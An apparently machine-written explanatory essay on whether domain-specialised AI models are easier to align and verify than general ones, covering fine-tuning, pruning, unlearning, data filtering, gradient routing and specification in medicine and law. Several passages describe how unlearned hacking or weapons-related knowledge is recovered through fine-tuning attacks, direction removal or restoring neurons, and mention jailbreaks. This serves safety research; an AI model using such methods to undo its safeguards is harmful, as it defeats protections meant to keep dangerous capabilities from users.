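# Is a narrow, domain-specialised AI model easier to align and verify than a general one?

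## What "narrow", "aligned" and "verified" mean

A domain-specialised AI model, or specialist, is a model or product for one field of work, such as medicine, law or programming. A general model answers questions and carries out tasks in almost any field. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on general models. Many people think specialists are safer. They reason that a specialist's makers can write down what it should do, test it on the inputs it will meet and notice when it fails, and that nobody can do this for a system that takes any request. How far this is true depends on what makes the product specialised, because products with that label differ greatly in what they can still do.

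The question matters to, for example, a hospital choosing between a medical model and a general chatbot for its doctors. Accuracy alone gives the hospital little reason to choose the medical model. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), on Google's family of medical models, includes scores on a set of multiple-choice medical questions. The larger medical model got 86.2% of them right, and Google's general Gemini 3 Pro got 88.1%. Among much smaller models, the general Qwen3 VL 4B got 78.3% and the newest medical model of the same size got 69.7%. Exam questions are a weak substitute for clinical work, and a small model that runs on the hospital's own machines has advantages that exams don't measure. But a hospital that prefers the medical model needs a reason other than accuracy, and the usual one given is that the model is easier to trust.

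*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) says that the most competent systems in any given domain are now general ones. It still favours narrow systems, because they may have fewer dangerous abilities and their internal workings may be easier to understand and verify. The paper presents these advantages only as possibilities, and they do not all apply to the same systems.

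### How a general model becomes a specialist

A language model is a neural network: many simple computing units, joined by connections whose strengths, the weights, are numbers. In pretraining, developers feed the network enormous amounts of text and have it predict each next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Whenever the network gave a low probability to the token that in fact came next, an algorithm shifts the weights a little so as to raise that probability. Written out, training looks for weights $\theta$ that make this sum small over a collection of texts $D$:

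$$L(\theta; D) = -\sum_{x \in D} \sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this stage uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A network that predicts medical articles, court judgments and Python programs well has also learned a good deal of medicine, law and programming, though nobody selected those subjects.

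A pretrained model continues text, so it may follow a question with three more questions instead of a helpful answer. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers, and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalises outputs and adjusts the model's weights to favour what earned rewards. The rewards may come from people's judgements of the outputs or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the result. Developers train refusals in the same way, by collecting requests they regard as harmful, such as requests for help with a weapon, and rewarding the model for declining them. The model still has the knowledge it gained in pretraining, which is why a jailbreak, a way of wording a request that gets the model to do what it was trained to refuse, can work.

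Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Bengio and colleagues give the example of fine-tuning a general model on a large collection of radiological images. In the simplest version, the formula above does not change. The maker of a medical specialist starts from the general model's weights, replaces $D$ with medical texts and continues training. The formula does not reward the model for losing its knowledge of chemistry or French, though some of that knowledge may fade as a side effect of the changing weights.

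The base model is the general model at the start of this process. Some writers use the term only for a model that has been pretrained and nothing more, but here it also covers models already trained in helpfulness and refusal, which makers of specialists often start from. According to Michaud and colleagues, most of today's domain-specific models are made by this process rather than trained from scratch on one domain.

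A company can also make a specialised system without changing the model's weights. It can take another firm's general model, add standing instructions to the start of every conversation, block certain inputs or outputs with filters, connect a database, and sell the result as a customer-service assistant.

### Aligning and verifying

Bengio and colleagues define alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. They add that the intentions may be those of the developer, the user or society. For a specialised model, the relevant people are mostly its developers and users, so aligning it means getting it to pursue what they intend.

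Verifying a system means showing that it does what it should. This requires a specification, which is a statement of what the system should and should not do, exact enough to tell whether a given behaviour meets it. The evidence can come from tests, which try some inputs, or from formal verification, which proves mathematically that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set.

A system can be aligned without being verified, and vice versa. Suppose a hospital assistant recommends the drug dose a careful pharmacist would for every patient, including newborns and people with failing kidneys, but the hospital has tried it on only forty adults. The assistant is aligned, but the hospital has almost no grounds for believing so. Now suppose another team writes the specification "never recommend more than the maximum daily dose in the formulary" and soundly proves that its assistant complies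 for every possible patient record. If that assistant recommends the maximum dose to everybody, it is verified but does nothing like what the team wanted. This problem is usually called goal misspecification, meaning that the objective someone wrote down is a poor proxy for the one they had in mind.

Narrowing a system can plausibly make it easier both to align and to verify, though in different ways. A smaller set of possible inputs makes the system easier to check, but doesn't by itself make the specification good.

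### Three kinds of narrowness

A system is narrow in capability if it can do little outside one domain, no matter who prompts it or how. It is narrow by fine-tuning if it is a general model that was trained further in one domain, which usually leaves most of its other abilities in place. It is narrow in permitted use if it is a general model limited to one domain by instructions, filters or restricted access. A product can be narrow in more than one of these ways.

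| System | In capability | By fine-tuning | In permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Yes | No | No |
| AlphaFold | Yes, though its domain is wide | No | No |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | No | Yes | No |
| Meditron | No | Yes | No |
| Clinical search product on a general model | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| General chatbot told to discuss only billing | No | No | Yes |

Game-playing programs are clear examples of narrow AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, cites Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as an early system with superhuman performance on a single task. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) uses a scale that measures depth and breadth separately. Depth is the share of people that a system outperforms at a task: over half for "competent", over 90% for "expert", over 99% for "virtuoso", and everyone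 for "superhuman". Breadth is the range of tasks on which the system reaches such a level. On this scale AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is superhuman at Go and not competent at anything else. A user can't prompt AlphaGo to draft a fraudulent email, because it takes board positions as input, not text.

Sources disagree about whether AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, is narrow. The essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which argues for building controllable tools instead of general superhuman systems, lists it as narrow AI alongside chess programs. Bengio and colleagues count its successor, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt such models to other tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact, finding the sites where small molecules bind and designing cyclic peptides. The first classification seems more useful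 for questions of safety, since AlphaFold can do nothing outside molecular biology. But a system's domain can be much larger than the task it is best known for, so verifying AlphaFold against a specification that covers only structure prediction would miss part of what people do with it.

Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of programming models from Alibaba, is less narrow than its name suggests. *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (Hui, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team started from the general Qwen2.5 models and continued training on more than 5.5 trillion tokens. That is far more training than most engineers would call fine-tuning, though it also adapts an existing model to a specialty. Most of the training text was a mix of 70% code, 20% ordinary text and 10% mathematics, and the team included the ordinary text to preserve general abilities.

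The developers also tried training on code alone. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many school and university subjects, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 42.8 when trained only on code and 62.9 when trained on the mix. The code-only version was slightly ahead on their two coding measures, by 49.8 to 48.3 and 40.3 to 38.3. The developers could therefore have had a somewhat narrower model without losing coding ability, but they chose the broader one, which did far better overall. Their largest model, which scored 79.1 on MMLU, is a generalist that is especially good at programming.

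*MEDITRON-70B* (2023) describes the medical counterpart, Meditron, which began as Meta's general model Llama-2 and was further pretrained on medical papers, abstracts and clinical guidelines. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) measures how much generality survives this kind of training in Google's medical models. On MMLU Pro, a harder version of the same exam, the 27-billion-parameter medical model scored 60.2, against 67.5 for the general model of the same size. On a multilingual version the two were nearly level, at 74.5 and 75.1. The medical training lowered the scores by a few points, but the model still knows more than medicine.

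In the last two rows of the table, the model itself is general, and the product is narrow because of what surrounds the model. A clinical search product typically searches a collection of medical papers for material relevant to a doctor's question, then has a language model write an answer from the results. The billing chatbot is restricted by a paragraph of instructions. Without the search step or the instructions, either system would discuss anything. Such products can be very good at what they do, and the restrictions may hold well in practice. But they only restrict how the model is used, and their strength depends on the instructions and filters, which have to be tested separately from the model.

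The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* set technical criteria, based on capability, for when a model counts as general-purpose under the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), the criteria start with whether a model can generate language, images or video and took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations to train. A model above that threshold still does not count as general-purpose if it is specialised, for instance in transcription or weather forecasting, and lacks general capabilities across a broad range of tasks.

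A subject label is therefore not enough to make a model narrow. The extra training of the largest Qwen2.5-Coder model alone took roughly $10^{24}$ operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, and its developers worked to keep its general abilities. It looks general-purpose by this test. A company that modifies someone else's general model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Most fine-tuned specialist models would fall well short of that.

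### A rival definition

In *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) proposes instead to measure narrowness by who adapts the system. On this definition, a system is narrow in a given setting if a human adjusts it from outside whenever a change in the setting requires it to behave differently. A chess engine is narrow in this sense. Large language models mostly are too, because people have to rewrite the prompt, fine-tune the model again or rebuild the search step whenever the job changes.

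Kriuk attaches a number to the idea, the adaptivity index:

$$\alpha = \left(1 - \frac{h}{h_{\max}}\right)\rho$$

In this formula, $h$ is the number of settings that people must choose by hand for each new task, $h_{\max}$ is the number for a hand-tuned specialist, and $\rho$ is the system's performance as a fraction of that specialist's. A system with a lower score is narrower in this sense. For example, a system that needs 5 settings where the specialist needs 50, and performs 95% as well, scores $0.9 \times 0.95 = 0.855$.

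This is a reasonable way to count the human labour behind AI, the book's subject, but a poor guide to which systems are safe to confine to one domain. It puts Deep Blue and a general chatbot in the same category, although only the chatbot can explain how to pick a lock. A jailbreak is also a case of a human changing a system's behaviour from outside, so a chatbot counts as narrower the more easily strangers can redirect it. Kriuk accepts the general point and says that capability and narrowness in this sense are independent.

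The definition does include one property that matters for verification, which is that the system is fixed. Kriuk argues that regulators in medicine, finance and transport can bound a system's error rate because its behaviour doesn't change once people have finished configuring it. Kriuk is right that fixed behaviour helps, since a test result from March is much weaker evidence about a system that somebody updated in April. But this applies to a frozen general model as much as to a frozen specialist.

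### The argument in four premises

The case for narrow models, put so that each part can be checked, runs as follows.

1. The model really lacks abilities outside its domain.
2. People can specify correct behaviour within the domain.
3. Tests or proofs can cover the domain.
4. Operators can detect departures from the specification when the system is in use.

If all four hold, a narrow model is easier to align, because there is less it could do wrong and a clear statement of what is right. It is also easier to verify, because checking can be nearly complete. A chess engine comes close to meeting all four conditions, and much of the argument's appeal comes from systems like it. Calling both AlphaFold and a medical chatbot "narrow" is misleading, because the chatbot is usually narrow only by fine-tuning or in permitted use.

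The premise about missing abilities holds only for a model that is narrow in capability. Fine-tuning slightly weakens some abilities, as the MedGemma scores illustrate, and restricting use removes none, though Michaud and colleagues, among others, study ways to cut a general network down to the wanted skills. If the premise fails, the argument becomes one about containment, in which the model could do other things but instructions and filters stop it. Containment may be good enough for many purposes, but it has to withstand people trying to get past the filters, which is not a concern with AlphaGo.

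Whether people can specify correct behaviour depends much more on the domain than on the model. The right answer to a question about chemotherapy is the same whether Meditron or a general chatbot gives it, so within a domain, correct behaviour is equally easy to specify for all three kinds of narrow model. The three kinds differ in how much the specification must cover outside the domain. For example, a customer might write to the billing chatbot about an overdue invoice and mention that they no longer want to live. The chatbot's specification, unlike a chess engine's, has to cover that message and every other message a customer might send, because the underlying model will produce some answer to all of them.

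How much tests or proofs can cover depends on what inputs the model can receive. Bengio and colleagues call a domain open-ended when it has so many possible situations that developers typically cannot anticipate and test them all. A text box is open-ended even on a hospital's website, and fine-tuning the model does not limit what people can type into it. A restriction on use can limit the inputs if something other than the model enforces it, such as a form that accepts only an age, a weight and a drug name. If the restriction is only a sentence in the model's instructions, developers also have to test whether the model follows it.

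Coverage also declines over time. Kriuk distinguishes several forms of distribution shift, the difference between the inputs a system was tested on and those it receives later. A dosing assistant could face any of them, however narrow it is. The hospital might open a children's ward and start treating different patients. An epidemic might change how common each diagnosis is, or a new guideline might change which dose is correct. Someone might also deliberately edit a record to obtain a drug.

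The premise about detection depends on a boundary that something outside the model can check. A restriction on permitted use naturally provides one. For example, even a crude filter can detect when a billing chatbot starts to recommend medicines. Fine-tuning doesn't provide such a boundary unless someone separately writes down what the specialist model is for. Narrow capability nearly eliminates off-topic behaviour, but errors inside the domain remain, and these are often the hardest to detect. An incorrect protein structure or drug dose has the same form as a correct one, so catching the error takes a laboratory measurement, a pharmacist or some other check that does not rely on the model.

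## Whether a capable model can be made narrow

The case for narrow models first assumes that the model lacks abilities outside its domain, either because it never learned them or because somebody removed them. Chess engines are narrow in the first way, but they don't have to read English or cover a subject as wide as medicine. For a model that does, both approaches are difficult, and it is hard to tell whether a removed ability is really gone.

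### Training on one domain from the start

The most obvious way to get a narrow model, training a fresh network only on the domain, can fail. Michaud and colleagues designed an artificial task to show how. The task uses parity, which is 1 if a set of bits contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. Each input consists of control bits and task bits. Each subtask has its own fixed positions among the task bits, and the control bits switch subtasks on or off. The network must give the parity of the task bits at all the positions that are switched on, without being told which positions belong to which subtask.

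Suppose there are two control bits and four task bits. Subtask A uses positions 1 and 3, subtask B uses positions 2 and 4, and the task bits are 1011.

| Control bits | Subtasks on | Bits that count | Number of ones | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A | 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 01 | B | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | A and B | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |

The last row is a composite task. A network that can already do A and B has an easy way to solve it, because the answer is the parity of the two simpler answers, 0 and 1.

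The main experiment used 64 task bits and four subtasks of four positions each, so the composite depended on 16 positions. The researchers trained 40 small networks, with different random starting weights, on the four simple subtasks and the composite together. Of these, 27 learned the composite within two billion examples, and most of those needed fewer than 200 million. The researchers then trained 40 networks on the composite alone, and none learned it.

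Parity is hard to learn because a network that uses 15 of the 16 correct positions does no better than chance, so training has no small improvement to build on. There are about 635,000 ways to choose four positions out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose sixteen. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the successful networks compute the four small parities in their first layer and combine them in the second. Networks with only one hidden layer learned much more slowly, and only 19 of 40 succeeded, which fits that explanation. Widening that layer until the network had as many weights as the two-layer version did not help.

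If real skills build on each other in this way, a model trained only on appellate judgments might never get good at them. Readers of judgments must already be able to follow a sequence of dates, add up damages and understand how people ordinarily behave, and judgments rarely exercise one of these skills alone. But the researchers call the task "fairly contrived" and do not know whether effects this strong occur in real domains. They also point out that narrow training often works. A self-driving car, for example, does not need to learn from a broad collection of text.

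AlphaFold is another success, since its makers trained it on proteins rather than on the internet. Driving and protein structure probably both supply their own easy cases. Driving footage, for example, includes empty straight roads as well as wet junctions at night. Neither system has to understand requests in ordinary language. A medical assistant does, and a patient describing a symptom may also mention a job, a holiday or a quarrel with a sister. Most of the breadth of today's specialist models comes from the need to understand what people write.

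### Cutting a general model down

If a model needs broad training to become good, its makers could train it broadly and then delete what the domain doesn't require. This is called pruning. It would be simple if each skill had its own neurons, the individual computing units of the network. Michaud and colleagues tested whether it does by giving every neuron an ablation score:

$$s_g = \left|\,E(\theta) - E(\theta_{-g})\,\right|$$

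Here $E$ is the network's average error on examples from the narrow domain, $\theta$ is its weights, and $\theta_{-g}$ is the same weights with neuron $g$ switched off. The score is how much this error changes without that neuron. Pruning removes the neurons with the lowest scores first.

Researchers first tried to narrow networks that had learned two unrelated composite parity tasks. They deleted as many neurons as they could while keeping the first task recoverable with a little retraining. In many of the networks, the second task was still partly recoverable too. The two skills shared neurons, to a degree that varied with the random starting weights.

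The researchers then trained the networks further on the first task with an extra penalty, known as the group lasso:

$$\min_\theta \; E(\theta) + \lambda \sum_{g} \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2}$$

$\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, which is smaller when the weights are concentrated in a few neurons. For example, a neuron with two weights, 3 and 4, adds a penalty of $\sqrt{9+16} = 5$. If the same total of squared weights, 25, is shared equally among four neurons, each adds 2.5, for a total of 10. After 10,000 steps of this training, the researchers could prune more heavily, and the ability to do the second task did not return at any level of pruning. So entangled skills can be separated, at least in a very small network.

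The next test used handwritten digits, with the even digits as the narrow domain. It started with a network with two layers of 1,200 neurons that recognised all ten digits, and the goal was to find the smallest network that still got 97% of even digits right. Pruning needed fewer neurons and less data than training from scratch. It also beat distillation, which trains a new network to imitate the outputs of an existing one. Only pruning could reliably reach 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons. Removing many neurons at once and then retraining often worked best.

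The last test used a language model, Llama-3.2-1B, with Python files as the domain. Pruning quickly raised the model's error on Python, but modest retraining lowered it again. For a given network size and amount of data, pruning and retraining again did much better than training from scratch or distilling. The penalty helped here too, but pruning and retraining without it seemed more efficient.

Deleting low-scoring parts gave the model a better start than deleting parts at random, but retraining closed the gap. In one comparison, by the time the model pruned by score had returned to the original's error of about 1.3, the randomly pruned model's error was 1.301. If Llama had a distinct set of Python neurons and the scores had identified it, random deletion should have done lasting damage.

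This is weaker evidence against separable skills than it looks. Computing exact scores for a language model takes too long, so Michaud and colleagues estimated them from the gradient, the direction in which training would change the weights. The estimates' correlation with the true scores was 0.80 on a logarithmic scale for neurons, but only 0.05 for the channels that carry results from one layer to the next. The comparison pruned both neurons and channels. Michaud and colleagues also say that their pruning method is simple and that a better one might succeed.

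A more serious gap for safety is that the experiments tested the digit and language models only inside the chosen domain. Nobody checked, for example, whether the pruned Python model could still write a persuasive letter in French. The experiments show that a small network can keep a skill after pruning, but only the parity experiment tested what else it keeps.

### Hidden or gone

A pruned model may keep a good deal of the original model's capability, including some it was supposed to lose, because it inherits the original's weights. Pruning is efficient for the same reason, since those weights already contain most of what the smaller model needs.

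Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of inherited weights in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on both languages until the two were almost indistinguishable, and did the same with a randomly initialised network. All three models then behaved as if they had never been trained on Korean. But when the researchers trained each one on Korean text, the formerly bilingual model learned the language much faster than the other two. The same happened with arithmetic, where the ability to remove was multiplication and division.

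Even perfect behaviour on every test question would not show that an ability is gone. A better test is to try to teach the ability again and see whether the model learns it faster than one that never had it. By this standard, an ability is gone if restoring it takes about as much training as teaching it the first time.

Unlearning is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a finished model, but the knowledge can usually be recovered. A simple version trains the model to do worse on unwanted text while training it normally on everything else. According to the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse such techniques. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) tested several methods on a standard benchmark and found that, even without retraining, some that scored consistently well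 on plain questions still leaked the information under strategically worded ones.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, looks inside models that had supposedly unlearned how to attack computer systems and concludes that most of the methods tested appear to hide the knowledge. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports the figures in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). On a test of 1,987 multiple-choice questions with four options, some of the models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers then ignored the letter each model chose and compared the probabilities it gave to the text of the four answers. On most of the questions they could answer before unlearning, 14 of 23 models still gave the correct answer the highest probability.

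Some of the methods, including those with the most impressive test scores, had in effect installed a switch that scrambled the model's internal computation when it processed text about cybersecurity. Others let the computation run and suppressed the answer in the last few layers. For two methods, removing a single direction of change from the internal signals raised the share of questions with the correct answer in first place from between 32% and 47% to between 72% and 84%. In several models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state brought some answers back.

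Fine-tuning attacks can recover facts that unlearning was meant to remove without teaching them again, as Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger showed in a 2024 experiment. They retrained unlearned models on some of these facts and tested the models on others that nobody could infer from the first group. Accuracy on the second group returned to 88% of its original level, so those facts must still have been in the weights.

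Distilling a model after unlearning makes the removed skill much harder to relearn than unlearning alone does. Lee and colleagues took models that had unlearned Korean, or multiplication and division, and trained new networks to imitate them. These students kept the wanted skills and relearned the unwanted ones far more slowly than their teachers, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. The students started from random weights, and the teachers' outputs contained little of the suppressed skill. A student can still pick up other unwanted traits from its teacher.

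Training a student from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it:

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise and $\beta$ sets its strength. At $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes, and as $\alpha$ rises less of the old network survives. Distillation then restores the wanted behaviour. At its strongest setting, the method matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60–80% of the computation, and it required labels on only 0.01% of the training data. The language models in these experiments had about 100 million parameters, or adjustable weights, which is tiny by current standards. Even so, the pattern is fairly clear. A method that keeps more of the old weights needs less computation but gives less assurance that the old abilities are gone.

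### Keeping knowledge out in the first place

Filtering deletes the unwanted subject from the training text, so it doesn't have to be removed from the model later. In the largest test described here, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, aiming for models that knew little about the biology relevant to weapons. Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. The strict version discarded all of these, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In the milder version, a small language model checked some of them and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used in training.

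The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. They scored at chance on the harder form of the weapons-biology test, which hides the answer options so that a model cannot use them as clues. They also did better on the relearning test than any earlier models, resisting 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of the missing material. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid the rival safeguards in the study but didn't affect the filtered models, because they had never learned the missing material.

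Filtering does not stop a model from using information supplied in its prompt, which matters a great deal for commercial specialist models. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant scientific abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well, because they could still read and reason about facts they had not learned in training. A clinical product that searches the medical literature gives its model the same kind of help, so anything the search can reach adds to what the product can do. In the study, another safeguard, which trains a model to scramble its own processing of harmful text, prevented the models from using the abstract this way, but it failed when attackers also fine-tuned the model.

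Filters also misclassify documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) notes that the classifier in the weapons-biology study caught 98% of the relevant documents, but over half of what it flagged was harmless. The paper instead studies gradient routing, which lets the model learn the unwanted subject but confines that knowledge to a part of the network that developers can delete.

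Their version reserves some neurons and attention heads (the components that move information between positions in the text) for the unwanted subject. When a training example is clearly about that subject, only the reserved part is updated. When an example is clearly about something else, the reserved part is switched off, so the rest of the network must work without it. When the subject is unclear, the whole network is updated. At the end of training, the developers set the reserved weights to zero.

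Gradient routing has an advantage over filtering when labels are wrong. If a biology document is missed, filtering lets the whole network learn from it, while gradient routing still mostly changes the part reserved for biology, because that part already handles the subject. Shilov and colleagues used gradient routing to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, then measured how much biology text the model needed to match one that had never lost the subject.

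| Method | Biology text needed to relearn (million tokens) |
|---|---|
| Unlearning a finished model | 13 |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 |
| Gradient routing | 92 |

The method needed about 6% more computation to reach the same general ability. It is unknown whether this works in a frontier model, though in tests on models of 8 to 64 million parameters, less of the unwanted knowledge leaked into the rest of the network as the models got larger.

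Most of this evidence is about removing one subject from a general model, which does not produce a specialist. A model that knows nothing about dangerous viruses but can discuss contract law and write Python is not narrow. A specialised medical model would have to lose everything except medicine. Filtering the training data that heavily amounts to training on one domain from scratch, with the problems described above. The most promising alternative is probably to distil a general model into a fresh network using only text from the domain. Michaud and colleagues did this with Python, but it took much more data than pruning, and they did not test what the new network could do outside Python.

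Even a perfectly confined specialist might keep the abilities people worry about most, because these are often part of its domain. Bengio and colleagues give the example of programming, where the same skill can be used for both legitimate work and cyberattacks. A medical model needs much of the biology that a filter for weapons-related knowledge would remove. Narrowing the model would usefully remove its ability to write malware, but would do little to prevent misuse of its medical knowledge.

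### Whether neurons have one job

Several findings from late 2026 suggest that networks are more orderly inside than most researchers believed, which might make precise pruning possible after all. The standard view, for example in the Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, is that each neuron contributes to several features of the computation, depending on context. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that this view is largely a misreading of early evidence. Cammarata estimates that in one open model, Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, if positive and negative activations count separately, and about 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and concedes that the estimate depends on how weak an activation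 can be and still count, and on what counts as "one thing".

Other groups have found similar order with different methods. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features that many researchers extract with a second network. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons add two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

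These results are compatible with Michaud and colleagues' finding that skills are spread across a network. A neuron can have one function while each skill uses thousands of neurons, and the same function can serve many domains. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron whose single function is to add the name "John" to the output, both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the Gospel writer. Deleting it to remove knowledge of hacking would also damage the model's knowledge of the Bible. They also found that making a model get one fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

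Measurements of how much of a network is in use at any moment support the same conclusion. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the 92.2% of neurons in a model's specialised blocks that were least active on each token, and the model's error rose by only 2.9%. The neurons that matter change from token to token, so this result doesn't show that the large network contains a single small one that could replace it. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models and found that larger models need more neurons per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, even though the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%. This suggests that the computation to be separated gets larger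 as models improve, though the study doesn't test Cammarata's claim about single jobs.

Legible neurons would still help with pruning, because developers could choose which neurons to delete by function instead of by a crude score. Nobody has yet used them to cut a capable general model down to one profession. So far they have been most useful for checking models, as when researchers used them to find that the unlearned models had kept their knowledge of hacking. A complete account of a large model's parts would be the surest guide to what a specialist model can still do, but it does not seem close. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team has shifted much of its effort away from that goal and toward safety work that can bring benefits within 18 months.

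## Whether correct behaviour is easier to specify in one domain

A specialised model that keeps most of its base model's abilities could still be safer than a general model if its makers can state exactly what it should do. People who argue that they can usually give three reasons. First, people who work in a field mostly agree on its goals, so nobody has to settle what medicine is for before building a medical assistant. Second, professions have written rules, and a doctor or lawyer who breaks them can lose the right to practise. Third, people can check many of the answers, for example by running a program or looking up a dose. The makers of a general chatbot don't have this help with many requests, such as how to word a difficult letter to a sister.

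Narrowing a model's domain makes the task itself, such as choosing the right drug and dose, a good deal easier to specify. It helps much less with the side constraints, which limit how the model may do the task. A medical assistant, for example, should admit what it doesn't know, keep records private and hand over to a human when a case is beyond it. Developers also need a training signal, meaning the examples or rewards that change the model, and that signal can be wrong even when the specification is right. Whether a narrower domain helps with the training signal depends on how well someone can measure success.

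### Medicine

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, shows how long a specification for one domain can get. It has 5,000 health conversations, with criteria for judging the reply to each. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar Chinese benchmark, 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) adds that the physicians came from 60 countries and that HealthBench covers seven themes and scores replies on five axes.

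*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion carries positive or negative points, and a grader marks it as met or not met. Suppose a parent writes that their two-month-old has a temperature of 38.5 °C and asks how much paracetamol to give. A fever at that age can mean a serious infection, so the baby needs to see a doctor quickly. Here is an invented set of criteria, with the marks for one possible reply.

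| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get the baby to a doctor urgently | +10 | No |
| Asks how the baby is feeding and breathing | +5 | Yes |
| Explains how to take the temperature reliably | +4 | Yes |
| Uses words a worried parent can follow | +3 | Yes |
| Gives a dose without asking the baby's weight | −8 | No |

The reply earns 12 of the 22 available points without mentioning what the parent most needed to hear.

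HealthBench lets some criteria make up for others in this way. The Chinese benchmark, which has 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each, gives no credit to a reply that falls below a threshold of 10 criteria met. A reply could pass that threshold without mentioning the doctor. How the points are combined is therefore part of the specification, and experts who agree on every criterion may disagree about it. Averages over many conversations also hide failures. On HealthBench, the worst-case performance of 2025's leading models was about a third lower than their average, and they were unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information.

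The criteria are also written for particular conversations, so the ones for the feverish baby don't cover a feverish grandfather. A longer list would not fix this limitation. HealthBench is in effect 5,000 worked examples, and developers have to hope that a model that does well on them has learned the general rule. The grader is itself a language model, GPT-4.1, and OpenAI checked its marks against physicians' judgements.

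Experts don't always agree on what breaks a rule. In *TRIDENT*, Hui, Dong and colleagues (2025) built a set of requests that a doctor, lawyer or financial adviser ought to refuse. They generated 1,000 candidates in each field and kept only those that three experts all agreed clearly violated a professional principle, which left 911 in finance, 887 in law and 837 in medicine. Reviewers also rejected vague candidates, so these losses don't measure disagreement alone, but the paper links the higher losses in medicine and law to ethical edge cases. Ordinary requests would probably divide experts more, because these candidates were generated to be violations.

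A company with a general chatbot can use HealthBench as easily as a company with a medical product, but it also needs similar lists of criteria for tax, plumbing and divorce, and for thousands of subjects where nobody has thought of writing one. The medical company has far less to specify, but the medical part is just as hard to write for either company.

### Law

Law has unusually explicit rules. The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which most US states have adopted in some form, cover what lawyers owe to clients, courts and opponents. TRIDENT uses them as its definition of safe behaviour in law. However, several rules can apply to the same request and conflict with each other.

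Suppose the owner of a small company tells an AI legal assistant that a former employee keeps complaining about unpaid overtime. The company's email system deletes messages after 30 days. The owner asks when a court would say the company should have expected a lawsuit. The date matters because a US company generally has to stop deleting relevant records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit.

A lawyer owes this client competent and candid advice, and the client needs the date to obey the law. But a client who wants to get rid of embarrassing emails needs the same date to claim that they disappeared before it. The Model Rules forbid lawyers to assist in conduct they know is criminal or fraudulent, or to help anyone destroy evidence unlawfully, but allow them to explain the legal consequences of what a client is considering. A good first answer is therefore fairly clear. The assistant should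 explain the test that courts use, warn that the complaints may already have triggered the duty, and tell the owner to switch off the automatic deletion now.

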